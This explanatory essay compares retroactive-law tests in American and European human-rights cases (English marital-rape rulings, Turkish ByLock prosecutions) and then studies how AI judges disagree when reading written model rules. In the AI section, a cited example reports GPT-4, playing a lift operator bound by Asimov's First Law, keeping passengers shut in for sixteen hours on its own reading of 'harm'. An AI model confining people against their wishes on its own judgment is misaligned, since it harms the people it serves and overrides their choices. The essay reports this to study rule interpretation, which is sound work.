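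An ex post facto challenge to legislation first requires a court to decide whether the law imposes a criminal penalty or a civil remedy, as the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Ellingburg v. United States*, a recent case about a federal statute on restitution to victims. The Court began with the statute's text and structure. If the penalty is criminal and the legislature has increased it for past conduct, the defendant does not also have to show that the increase was unforeseeable, as Lancaster did when he challenged a judicial decision.

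## The European test: marital rape in England and messaging-app users in Türkiye

American judges had to find a limit on courts in the Due Process Clause because the Ex Post Facto Clauses mention only the passing of laws. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds forty-six states, covers both legislatures and courts. It forbids a state to convict a person of an act that was not a crime under national or international law when it was committed, or to impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. Someone who has lost in the national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which can rule that the state broke the Convention but cannot quash the conviction.

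### What Article 7 requires

The standard statement of the test comes from two marital rape cases from England that the European Court of Human Rights decided on 22 November 1995. In one of them, *Case of S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the court explained that "law" in Article 7 includes unwritten law, including case law. People must be able to tell from the wording of an offence, helped if necessary by the courts' interpretation of it, what will make them criminally liable. Courts must not read a criminal law broadly against a defendant, "for instance by analogy".

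The judges accepted that even a clearly drafted law needs some interpretation. Courts may therefore clarify the rules of criminal liability from case to case, provided that any development is "consistent with the essence of the offence" and "could reasonably be foreseen".

| Point | Article 7 | American law |
|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Covered | Covered by the Ex Post Facto Clauses |
| New judicial readings | Covered by the same words | Covered only by the Due Process Clause, under *Bouie* |
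| Foreseeability | The development "could reasonably be foreseen" | The new reading was not "unexpected" |
| Fit with earlier law | Consistent with "the essence of the offence" | Not "indefensible" under the law already expressed |
| Heavier penalties | Expressly forbidden | Forbidden to legislatures, while courts need only satisfy *Bouie* |
| Exception | Acts already criminal under "the general principles of law recognised by civilised nations" | No equivalent |

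Under the European test, the state loses if the ruling fails either condition. On a literal reading of Brennan's phrase "unexpected and indefensible", the state loses only if the ruling is both. Applying a well-supported reading that no lawyer foresaw would therefore violate Article 7, but *Bouie* did not decide whether it would violate due process.

In another respect the European test is easier on the state. The test is whether people could have foreseen a *development* in the law, so a defendant can lose because he should have predicted that judges would change a rule. No Strasbourg judge objected to this test in the English cases. When the majority in *Rogers* asked the same question six years later, Justice Scalia thought it was the wrong one.

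### The husband's immunity and its exceptions

Sir Matthew Hale, an English chief justice, wrote in a book published in 1736 that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. Hale thought that by marrying him she had consented to sex and could not withdraw her consent. Lawyers accepted this as a common-law rule, and there seems to be no record of anyone prosecuting a husband for raping his wife before 1949. After that, judges continued to state the rule but made exceptions to it.

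| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1949 | *R v Clarke*: a husband loses the immunity if a court has ordered that his wife need not live with him |
| 1954 | *R v Miller*: a judge says in dictum that an agreement to separate would also end it |
| 1974 | *R v O'Brien*: a provisional divorce decree ends it |
| 1976 | *R v Steele*: an injunction against molesting the wife, or a promise to the court not to, ends it. Parliament defines rape as "unlawful" intercourse without consent |
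| 1984 | An official law-reform committee recommends keeping the immunity, with one new exception |
| 1986 | *R v Roberts*: the wife's supposed consent does not revive when a non-molestation order expires |
| 12 November 1989 | C.R. attacks his wife |
| 30 July 1990 | The trial judge rules that C.R. has no immunity |
| 17 September 1990 | The Law Commission, the official law-reform body, provisionally proposes abolition |
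| 18 September 1990 | S.W. attacks his wife |
| November 1990 to January 1991 | One trial judge holds that the immunity does not exist, and two hold that it does |
| 14 March 1991 | The Court of Appeal abolishes it in *R v R* |
| 23 October 1991 | The House of Lords, then the highest court, agrees |
| 3 November 1994 | Parliament removes the word "unlawful" from the definition |

C.R. was the defendant in *R v R*. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of C.R. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), his wife had moved to her parents' house with their son, leaving a letter saying she meant to petition for divorce. He told her by phone that he would "see about a divorce" too. Twenty-two days after she left, he forced his way into the house while her parents were out, tried to have sex with her against her will and squeezed her neck with both hands.

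His trial judge, Mr Justice Owen, left the immunity in place but held that a wife's supposed consent ended if the couple had agreed, even by implication, to separate, or if one of them had moved out and made it clear that the consent was over. C.R. then pleaded guilty to attempted rape and assault and was sentenced to three years in prison.

The Court of Appeal went further. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, wrote that judges had been "paying lip-service" to Hale since 1949 while multiplying the exceptions, and that it was time to declare that "a rapist remains a rapist". He called this "the removal of a common law fiction" and denied that it created a new offence. The House of Lords agreed, mainly because the position of married women had changed since Hale's day.

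The word "unlawful" in the 1976 definition was the main obstacle. Sex without consent is unlawful anyway, so the word seemed to mean something more, perhaps "outside marriage". On that reading, Parliament had written Hale's rule into the statute. Both courts held that the word added nothing. In *Bouie*, South Carolina's judges had likewise denied a defendant the protection a statutory word appeared to give him, although "entry" has a much plainer meaning than "unlawful".

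S.W.'s case fit the exceptions less closely. He and his wife still lived in the same house, where they had slept apart for one night by his account and five by hers. On the evening of 18 September 1990 she told him she regarded the marriage as over. He threw her out, bruising her arm. When she came back later that night he had sex with her, and she told the neighbours and the police that he had raped her at knife-point.

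By the time of S.W.'s trial in April 1991, the Court of Appeal had decided *R v R*, and the trial judge, Mr Justice Rose, followed it. When S.W. raised Article 7, Rose answered, among other things, that the common law is "deemed to be always that which it is currently declared to be", the old theory that judges only discover the law. The jury convicted S.W. of rape, threatening to kill and assault.

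### Why the Strasbourg judges found no violation

The European Court of Human Rights unanimously ruled against both men. It left the meaning of "unlawful" to the English courts, whose job is to interpret English law, and saw no reason to disagree with them.

The European Court of Human Rights held that *R v R* had only continued "a perceptible line of case-law development". A husband who forced his wife to have sex could already be guilty of rape in various circumstances, and the English courts had been moving towards treating him like anyone else. The European Court found that this movement was "consistent with the very essence of the offence" and had gone far enough by the date of each attack to make the end of the immunity reasonably foreseeable.

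The judges also wrote that rape is so plainly debasing that convicting these men could not conflict with the purpose of Article 7, which is to prevent arbitrary punishment. They added that abandoning the immunity was consistent with "a civilised concept of marriage" and with respect for human dignity.

### Whether moral progress replaced foreseeability

The obvious objection is that the court called the change foreseeable because it approved of it. Its remarks about dignity apply equally to any period. A husband who raped his wife in 1940 violated her dignity just as much, but nobody would say that English law had warned him that he could be convicted of rape. Dignity & Democracy, a University of Exeter blog, understandably calls the changed status of married women "undoubtedly" a driving force in the court's reasoning.

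The list of exceptions could suggest either that the courts would abolish the immunity or that they would keep it. A judge who holds that a husband loses his immunity once a court has made an order implies that he keeps it until then. The courts in *Miller* and *Steele* had said that a wife did not revoke her consent even by filing for divorce. On 17 September 1990, the day before S.W.'s attack, the Law Commission wrote that it was "generally accepted" that, subject to the exceptions, a husband could not be convicted of raping his wife. Over the next four months, two of the three trial judges who considered the point felt bound to keep the immunity, though both said they regretted it. One of them, Mr Justice Rougier, objected to convicting a man "by means of decisions of the law ex post facto".

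The court did not handle the dates carefully. In describing the developing case law, both judgments refer to material that includes those trial rulings and the Law Commission's paper. The trial rulings came after both attacks, and the paper came ten months after C.R.'s. Under *Bouie*, only law expressed before the conduct would count. The court also used the same wording for both men, although their attacks were ten months apart and Owen's ruling fell between them. The judgment in S.W.'s case refers to his conviction for "attempted rape", which was C.R.'s offence. This suggests that the judges assessed foreseeability once, without asking separately what each man could have known.

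The European Commission of Human Rights, a separate body that examined complaints first until 1998, had also rejected both complaints, by fourteen votes to three in C.R.'s case and eleven to six in S.W.'s. In *C.R. v. the United Kingdom, Dissenting Opinion of Mr. L. Loucaides*, Loucaides accepted that the law needed to change but thought Parliament should have changed it. Even Liddy, who voted for the government in C.R.'s case, called *R v R* "a fundamental change of the law" in *C.R. v. the United Kingdom, Concurring Opinion of Mrs. J. Liddy*.

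The best reply is that rape meant intercourse without consent, and husbands were immune only because the law treated their wives as always consenting. Once judges had accepted that a wife could withdraw that consent, the remaining question was what formality she had to go through first, and for forty years they had kept reducing the formalities. A lawyer in 1989 could not safely have advised a husband that the courts would go no further.

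On this view, the moral argument belongs under the "essence" part of the test, not under foreseeability. A court that extended rape to cover a quite different wrong, such as deceiving someone about money to get them to have sex, would have trouble showing that the new crime was of the same kind. Removing an exception that contradicted the definition of the crime raises no such difficulty, but the state must still prove foreseeability from the case law alone.

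The reply is fairly convincing for C.R. His wife had left, they were both talking about divorce, and judges had already said that an agreement to separate would end the immunity. It is much less convincing for S.W., whose wife had told him only that evening that the marriage was over. The government had argued that C.R.'s conduct fell within the existing exceptions, but the court thought it unnecessary to decide whether either man's did.

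Neither man could have believed that he was acting lawfully, since violence against a wife was already a crime. According to an opinion from S.W.'s case on Lexploria, a legal database, he could have been charged with assault, which carried a different penalty. The judge gave him five years for rape, two years for the threat to kill and three months for the assault. The two shorter terms ran one after the other, alongside the five years, so the end of the immunity more than doubled his sentence. This is the same kind of change as in *Rogers*, where a man who knew he was committing a serious crime learned afterwards that it was a more serious one.

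### How ByLock came to prove membership

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government, and more than 250 people died. The authorities blamed followers of Fetullah Gülen, a Turkish citizen living in Pennsylvania, whose movement had worked openly in Turkish schools and student housing for decades. The authorities call the movement FETÖ/PDY, short for "Fetullahist Terrorist Organisation/Parallel State Structure". A Turkish court first designated it a terrorist organisation a month before the coup attempt, and the Court of Cassation, the country's highest criminal court, did so in 2017.

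Prosecutors relied mainly on article 314 § 2 of the Criminal Code, which had punished membership of an armed terrorist organisation since 2005 and whose wording did not change. The code did not define an armed organisation or say how to recognise a member, so the Court of Cassation had supplied an interpretation, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) sets out at length. A defendant's acts had to be continuous, varied and intense enough to show an "organic link" with the organisation's hierarchy. Conviction also required direct intent, meaning that the defendant had joined knowingly and willingly, aware of the organisation's purpose.

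The intent requirement was important because many people had joined the movement believing it was a religious or educational group. The Court of Cassation acknowledged this in September 2017. It described seven layers of membership and said trial courts had to examine, case by case, whether people in the lowest layers knew the organisation's real aims. A month later it overturned the conviction of a man who had attended the movement's religious meetings, subscribed to its newspapers and sent his child to one of its schools.

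The courts treated ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, differently. According to Euronews (2023), they held that its makers had designed it only for the organisation's members and disguised it as an app for everyone. They concluded that anyone who used ByLock was a member and must therefore have had the necessary intent.

The last step does not follow, even if the claim about the app is true. A religious network could give its volunteers a private messaging app and hide from most of them that its leaders are planning a coup. Use of the app may show who belongs to the network, but not who knows about the plan. The Court of Cassation had itself said that people in the lower layers might not know. Treating use of the app as conclusive removed the requirement that the defendant knew of the organisation's violent purpose and wanted to be part of it.

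### The Yalçınkaya judgment

Yüksel Yalçınkaya was a teacher from Kayseri. Verfassungsblog's *Strasburg Weighs In On Political Persecution In Turkey* (2023) recounts that the government dismissed him by emergency decree, and that prosecutors then relied on his use of ByLock and his membership of a teachers' union and an association, both of which the government had also closed by decree. The Turkish courts convicted him under article 314 § 2.

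The Grand Chamber, the largest panel of the European Court of Human Rights, decided *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* on 26 September 2023. It rejected several of the broader arguments against the prosecutions. It held that the offence, as the statute and case law defined it, was clear enough. The state could also prosecute people for membership before any court had designated the organisation as terrorist, and Gülen's acquittal on a similar charge in 2008 did not rule out a different conclusion later.

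But the judges voted eleven to six that Türkiye had violated Article 7. The Turkish courts had inferred guilt automatically from the use of ByLock, without asking whether Yalçınkaya had done and intended what the offence required. The European Court of Human Rights called this interpretation "expansive and unforeseeable" and at odds with the essence of an offence that required specific intent. The interpretation therefore failed both parts of the 1995 test. The court also found violations of the rights to a fair trial and to freedom of association.

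Turkish courts widened the offence in article 314 through what they accepted as proof. They did not announce a new meaning of "member", as South Carolina's judges had announced that "entry" included staying. The statute and the courts' interpretation of it did not change, and judges continued to say that the offence required intent. A lawyer who had read every leading judgment on the article would have told a client that using an app was not enough for a conviction, but in practice the courts treated it as enough.

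Türkiye had declared a state of emergency after the coup attempt and given notice that it was suspending some of its Convention duties, but it was still bound by Article 7, which states may not suspend even in wartime.

### What the Turkish courts did next

Courts had convicted many other people on the same reasoning. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *Grand Chamber judgment Yuksel Yalcinkaya v. Turkiye* (2023), about 8,500 similar applications were already pending, and many more could follow because the authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users. The court called the problem systemic and told Türkiye to take general measures to address it.

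According to Euronews, the Turkish justice minister called it "unacceptable" for the Strasbourg court to re-examine evidence that Turkish courts at every level had found sufficient. Yalçınkaya obtained a retrial, and in September 2024 a court in Kayseri convicted him again.

The record of Türkiye's highest courts is more mixed. The Constitutional Court found that Bilal Celalettin Şaşmaz's conviction breached the principle of legality. The evidence against him included discussion meetings, membership of an affiliated union and contacts with alleged organisers. Nobody had shown that he knew the movement was a terrorist organisation, so he could not "reasonably have foreseen" that these activities would make him a criminal. The court upheld convictions in other cases, where defendants had held responsible posts or used code names.

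The Strasbourg court has continued to find violations in ByLock cases. Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) covers *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye*, a ruling in favour of 239 people. In December 2025 the court decided another 2,420 applications in one day, according to *The European Court of Human Rights December 16, 2025 Judgments on Türkiye* (2025), from the blog TRNEWS. Such rulings are poor evidence of how Turkish judges decide cases now, because years can pass between a conviction and a judgment in Strasbourg. But in 2026 the Turkish human rights group İHD was still urging the courts to apply *Yalçınkaya*, as Turkish Minute reported.

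### Yasak: intent without the app

The case against Şaban Yasak did not depend on ByLock. According to the Turkish courts, he rose between 2009 and 2014 from leader of one of the movement's student houses to a post covering about twenty of them. Witnesses said he used a code name. He had also deposited 2,000 lira in a bank linked to the movement, and an affiliated company had paid his social-security contributions. A court in Çorum sentenced him to seven years and six months for membership.

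A seven-judge Chamber unanimously found no violation of Article 7 in August 2024, because the Turkish courts had considered a range of evidence rather than a single app. On 5 May 2026 the Grand Chamber found a violation by eleven votes to six, according to the ECBA's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026). The ECBA, an association of criminal defence lawyers, had intervened in the case.

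The majority thought the Çorum trial court had listed the evidence and then simply declared that Yasak had the required intent. His alleged membership ended in 2014, at least a year and a half before the coup attempt and at a time when nobody had attributed any violence to the movement. All his posts were in education. The trial court had not explained how running student houses showed that he knew of terrorist aims, or where he stood in the seven-layer hierarchy.

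Six judges dissented on Article 7. They argued that Turkish law clearly required intent, which was enough to satisfy the article. In their view, a trial court's failure to look for intent in the evidence might have made the trial unfair under Article 6, but the European Court had already ruled Yasak's Article 6 complaint inadmissible. One of the six, Judge Ní Raifeartaigh, also wrote separately. She agreed with every criticism of the Turkish courts but thought the majority had turned intent into a "stand-alone Article 7 requirement, uncoupled from foreseeability".

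In the dissenters' view, Yasak could complain only about the evidence, since no court had changed the meaning of membership. Brennan had also separated missing evidence from a changed meaning in *Bouie*. *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (Yeşil, 2026) likewise treats the Yasak judgment as an extension of *Yalçınkaya*.

The dissenters underrate the importance of intent in this offence, though they are right that a person cannot foresee a trial judge's mistakes and that not every gap in a judge's reasoning should count as punishment without law. The government conceded at the hearing that none of Yasak's acts was illegal in itself. A student who ran a dormitory for a respected religious movement in 2012 had no reason to think he was committing a crime unless he knew what its leaders were planning, so a court that convicts him without establishing that knowledge also punishes him without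 fair warning. The Turkish Constitutional Court made this connection in Şaşmaz's case. The Strasbourg majority mentioned foreseeability but did not rest its conclusion on it, which left the judgment more open to the dissenters' criticism than it needed to be.

The court awarded Yasak nothing for the violation of Article 7, reasoning that he could ask the Turkish courts to reopen his case. Yasak had already served his time and fled to Germany, which granted him asylum in June 2024. Judge Guerra Martins, who wanted to award him compensation, thought it unreasonable to expect him to trust the system that had imprisoned him. The court went much further in another 2026 Grand Chamber judgment, *Kavala v. Türkiye (No. 2)*, in which it found other violations of the Convention. According to Bianet's *A comprehensive legal summary of the ECtHR Grand Chamber's judgment*, the court ordered Kavala's release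 and said that his conviction should be regarded as "null and void".

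## One written set of rules read by five AI judges

In most of the cases so far, the wording of a law stayed the same while courts disagreed about what it covered. Companies that build AI models face a similar problem. They write rules for their models in ordinary language and often have another AI model decide whether an output complies. The rules are called a specification, and the model that applies them is called an AI evaluator, or AI judge.

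*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with an exchange in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played a lift operator that had to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside, reasoning that the virus was worse than confinement. The printed transcript ends sixteen hours later, with the doors still shut and one passenger crying. GPT-4 had followed the First Law on one reading of "harm", but few people would have expected the law to authorise imprisonment.

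### How a written principle becomes a training signal

A judge's reading matters most when developers use its verdicts to train other models. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Developers first write a list of principles, called the "constitution", and then train the model in two phases.

In the first phase, the developers take a model that follows instructions, even bad ones, and give it harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer against one principle chosen at random, and the original model revises the answer. After several rounds with different principles, the developers train a new model on the revised answers. In the second phase, this new model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a random principle. The developers reward the model for producing the kind of answer the judge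 picks.

The model therefore learns the judge's interpretation of the principle. If the principle is to minimise harm and the judge counts hurt feelings as harm, the model may learn to praise bad business plans, even though nobody wrote a rule against frank criticism.

He et al. compare writing the principles in Constitutional AI to legislation, judging answers to adjudication, and updating the model to enforcement. They point out that legislatures leave records that help courts interpret unclear words. In *Keeler*, for instance, the drafters' note to California's Penal Code showed what they had meant by "human being". The judges in Constitutional AI have no such record.

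Some of the ambiguity comes from how people write the principles. Anthropic once invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. One proposal was that AI should not have human emotions, and another was that it should have emotion. The developers filtered out many of the contradictions, but the final list included vague principles, such as choosing the "most acceptable" response.

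### Five judges and a measure of disagreement

For their main experiment, He and colleagues took 56 principles from the 2023 constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic has since replaced that list with a much longer document. The principles were written for a judge choosing between two responses, so the researchers turned each into a rule for a single response. For example, "choose the response that most supports" equality became "your response must support" it.

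The judges were five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Each judge read one rule, one user's prompt and the reply, then answered yes or no to whether the reply complied, with a confidence score but no reasons. All five judges applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations. The researchers then tested the five rules the judges disagreed on most on 5,000 conversations.

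They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is. If a share *p* of the judges answers yes and the rest answer no, the entropy in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When all five judges agree, H is 0. When they split four to one, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the two terms are 0.26 and 0.46, so H is 0.72 bits. A three-to-two split gives 0.44 plus 0.53, or 0.97 bits, the maximum for five judges. A rule's score is the average H over all the conversations.

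Entropy does not depend on which judges are right. It is zero when all five make the same mistake, and a lone judge who disagrees with the other four raises it by the same amount whether that judge is right or wrong.

### The rules that divided the judges

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often on Rule 3, in 94 per cent of conversations. It requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" as well as to fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed in 86 per cent of conversations on Rule 47, which requires a response to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

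Five people tossing coins would also fail to agree 94 per cent of the time, with an average entropy of 0.83 bits. The judges' average on Rule 3 was 0.81. Each model gave its most likely answer, so the models may have been applying consistent but incompatible interpretations of the rule rather than guessing.

This could happen because most conversations have nothing to do with equality, and the judges had no way to answer that the rule did not apply. If a user asks for a soup recipe, a strict judge could say that the recipe does not "clearly recognize" any right, while a lenient one could say that nothing in it goes against equality.

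The study's design probably increased the disagreement. Judging which of two answers better supports equality, as Constitutional AI normally requires, is often easier than judging whether a soup recipe supports it enough. The high figures for Rules 3 and 47 are therefore good evidence that judges can read the same sentence very differently, but weaker evidence of how often they disagree in training.

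The judges agreed most often on Rule 5, about freedom of thought, expression and religion, and Rule 2, about torture and slavery, but at least one judge dissented in 21 per cent of conversations for Rule 5 and 24 per cent for Rule 2. This agreement did not prove that the two rules were clear. When the researchers told a single model, Qwen2.5, to read the rules in twelve different ways, Rules 2 and 5 were among the five that gave the most varied verdicts. The judges agreed less often on Rule 3, yet Qwen2.5's verdicts on it hardly changed however it was told to read the rule.

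Agreement among five judges on Rule 2 may reflect a shared habit of reading it one way rather than clear wording. A new judge without that habit could reach different verdicts from the same words.

### Telling the judges how to read

The twelve ways of reading came from American law. Ten were canons (rules of thumb for interpreting legal texts) that He and colleagues took from a book by Bryan Garner and Justice Scalia, who wrote the main dissent in *Rogers*. The other two were general approaches. A judge given the "narrow" approach was told to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, while one given the "broad" approach was told to serve the rule's purpose, even if that meant departing from the text.

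The researchers first checked how the judges read a rule without instructions. They took conversations in which Narrow and Broad led a judge to opposite verdicts, and checked which one its uninstructed verdict matched. All five judges leaned towards Broad on average, although most read a few rules narrowly, including one against toxicity, racism and sexism.

A broad reading of a criminal statute usually makes more people guilty, but a broad reading here can be more lenient than a literal one. A judge that applies a rule on human survival by its purpose may pass the soup recipe, which a literal judge could fail for doing nothing to "minimize existential risks". The result still shows that leaving out instructions is not neutral, because each model already has its own way of reading.

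The researchers then gave all five judges the same instruction and measured the entropy again on the five most divisive rules. The table gives their results for six of the twelve strategies.

| Strategy | Rule 3: equality | Rule 21: few assumptions about the user | Rule 46: caution | Rule 47: humanity's benefit | Rule 54: human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
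| Narrow | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Broad | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Omitted Case: add nothing that the text does not state or imply | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Negative Implication: treat a list as complete | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Surplus Meaning: give every word some effect | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Harmonization: make the parts of a rule compatible | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

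Average entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of twelve strategies and five rules. The three increases were tiny and within the margin of error, as were some of the decreases. No strategy was best for every rule. Negative Implication helped most with Rules 3 and 54 but had no effect on Rule 46. Even the best strategy left entropy at 0.57 for Rule 47, so the judges still disagreed often.

A lower average can also hide new disagreements. The researchers compared how much each strategy reduced entropy where the judges had at first disagreed with how much it raised entropy where they had at first agreed. For Rule 47, only Surplus Meaning had a larger reduction than increase. This comparison is harsh because it gives the 14 per cent of conversations on which the judges had agreed as much weight as the other 86 per cent. Still, a developer who has already told users how a rule applies to common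 cases would want to know that a new instruction might create disagreement about those cases.

Switching between Broad and Narrow often reversed a judge's verdict, although the rule and the conversation stayed the same. Only the interpretation attached to the rule, which lawyers call a gloss, had changed.

### Rewriting the rules

He and colleagues also tried changing the text, much as a legislature might amend a statute that courts keep reading differently. They had a single judge, Qwen2.5, apply each of the twelve strategies. A smaller model proposed new wordings for the five rules whose readings varied most, and the researchers looked for versions on which the twelve readings agreed.

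The researchers tried two methods. In the first, the smaller model saw examples of difficult conversations and proposed ten revisions per round, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the second, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, basing 80 per cent of the reward on agreement and 20 per cent on staying close to the original wording. Seven people then checked whether the revisions had kept the original meaning.

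| Rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| 4 | Respect people's privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| 5 | Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
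| 42 | Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| 53 | Minimise long-term risks to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These small edits produced large improvements, but some of the improvements came from making the rules less demanding. The original Rule 2 required a model to oppose torture, while the new one only requires it not to support torture. The soup recipe only arguably passed the old rule but clearly passes the new one. Most of the seven checkers thought the edit preserved the meaning, although their average score was only 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. A legislature may reasonably prefer a narrower rule that everyone understands, but it should be aware that it is narrowing the rule.

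The entropy figures for Rules 42 and 53 do not show whether the twelve readings now agreed that ordinary replies comply or that they fail. The researchers also tested the revisions on one judge with twelve instructions, so their test does not show whether five different models would agree on the new wording.

The first method failed badly in one case, turning the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Judges can fairly easily agree on whether a response contains a song. He and colleagues accept that more consistent verdicts do not necessarily match what the rule's author wanted, and they recommend that people review the results.

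### Frontier models and OpenAI's specification

The five judges were modest open-weight models even when the study appeared, and developers have since released much stronger ones. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on leading models. In it, three of that year's strongest models judged responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models.

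Zhang and colleagues looked for hard cases. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real use, paired them at random and had AI models write requests that set one value against the other. In one, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve leading models answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value, and used the spread of scores to measure disagreement. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

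Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the whole Model Spec and assessed 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models. Claude found a problem with 48.1 per cent of them, Gemini with 36.5 per cent and o3 with 35.5 per cent. Claude and o3 agreed on 68 per cent of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72 per cent, and o3 and Gemini on 77 per cent. Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

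The researchers read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 approved because the course contained nothing false. Claude judged the course inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. In another case, about how banks assess loans, o3 was stricter because it judged a disclaimer necessary and Claude did not.

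The results also depended on how Zhang and colleagues combined the judges' verdicts. They looked for requests on which all five OpenAI models broke the Model Spec. Among the requests that divided those models most, 9.7 per cent met this test if two of the three judges had to object to each response, but 49.4 per cent did if one objection was enough. Anyone who relies on a panel of AI judges therefore has to decide how many votes establish a violation, and the Model Spec does not specify a number.

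Zhang and colleagues treat disagreement between models as a sign that the specification is defective. A year later, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) argued that this test can produce both false positives and false negatives. Models may answer differently because their developers trained them differently, perhaps on an earlier version of the document. Models may also all resolve a real contradiction in the same way, so nobody notices it.

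This objection is strong against the comparison of the twelve models' answers. It is weaker against the three judges, who all read the same version of the Model Spec and the same responses, though their training may still have affected how they interpreted the Spec.

Xie and colleagues examined the text directly. They split the Model Spec into 405 rules and had an AI model search groups of related rules for pairs that no response could satisfy together. It reported 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to code that contains a syntax error, and to return only the code. One rule forbids changes the user did not request, and another requires code that runs. OpenAI's staff responded positively and began discussing the five cases internally.

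Five confirmed contradictions among 405 rules is not many, although the search may have missed some. In the home-school and loan cases, the judges disagreed about how far a single requirement went, not about rules that contradicted each other. That is closer to the dispute over "entry" in *Bouie*.

### When judges agree

AI judges agree much more often on narrow, concrete questions. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 572,645 outputs into five categories, mainly according to whether they contained explicit reasoning. They chose the same category 96.92 per cent of the time. Although these models are far newer than those of Zhang and colleagues, the figure does not necessarily show that progress has solved the problem.

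Older models can do nearly as well on a simple question, though. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) used two of the judges from He and colleagues' panel, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, to assess 140 responses to harmful requests. The judges agreed 94.9 per cent of the time on whether the model had complied with the request. They gave the same harmfulness score only 63 per cent of the time, although their scores were rarely more than a point apart.

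*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also warns that high raw agreement can mislead. If 95 out of 100 outputs are obviously harmless, two judges who approve everything will agree perfectly. The paper found that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but differed substantially from one another, especially on cultural sensitivity, and that adding more judges did not guarantee reliable results.

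Similar rankings can also hide disagreements. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on the legal work of magistrates, four judges put the models in almost the same order. But two judges can agree that one model writes better judgments than another and still disagree about a particular judgment.

People do not always agree either. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether responses violated a set of rules. An AI judge agreed with them 86.7 per cent of the time, and after correcting for chance, its agreement with them was about the same as their agreement with one another. A developer who replaced AI judges with people would still face disagreements over interpretation.

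One remedy is to write much longer rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment that runs to more than 300 lines, written so that readers decide borderline cases by the text rather than by their own views. This approach is sensible for a single kind of harm, but for a document as broad as the Model Spec, it would give judges many more rules and exceptions to reconcile.

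Some rules have a right answer, so researchers can measure errors directly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on rules with exceptions inside exceptions. The models had largely stopped making the mistakes seen in earlier tests, but three of four set-ups failed the same new scenario. A panel of those four would probably have outvoted the correct one, so agreement among models is a poor substitute for checking the answer. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional reasoning and found that they labelled fewer than 70 per cent of cases correctly.

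### Precedent, appeal and published reasons

Courts manage disagreements between human judges with precedent, appeals and published reasons. He et al. (2025) wrote that Constitutional AI had no comparable protections. OpenAI has since described some practices that resemble them.

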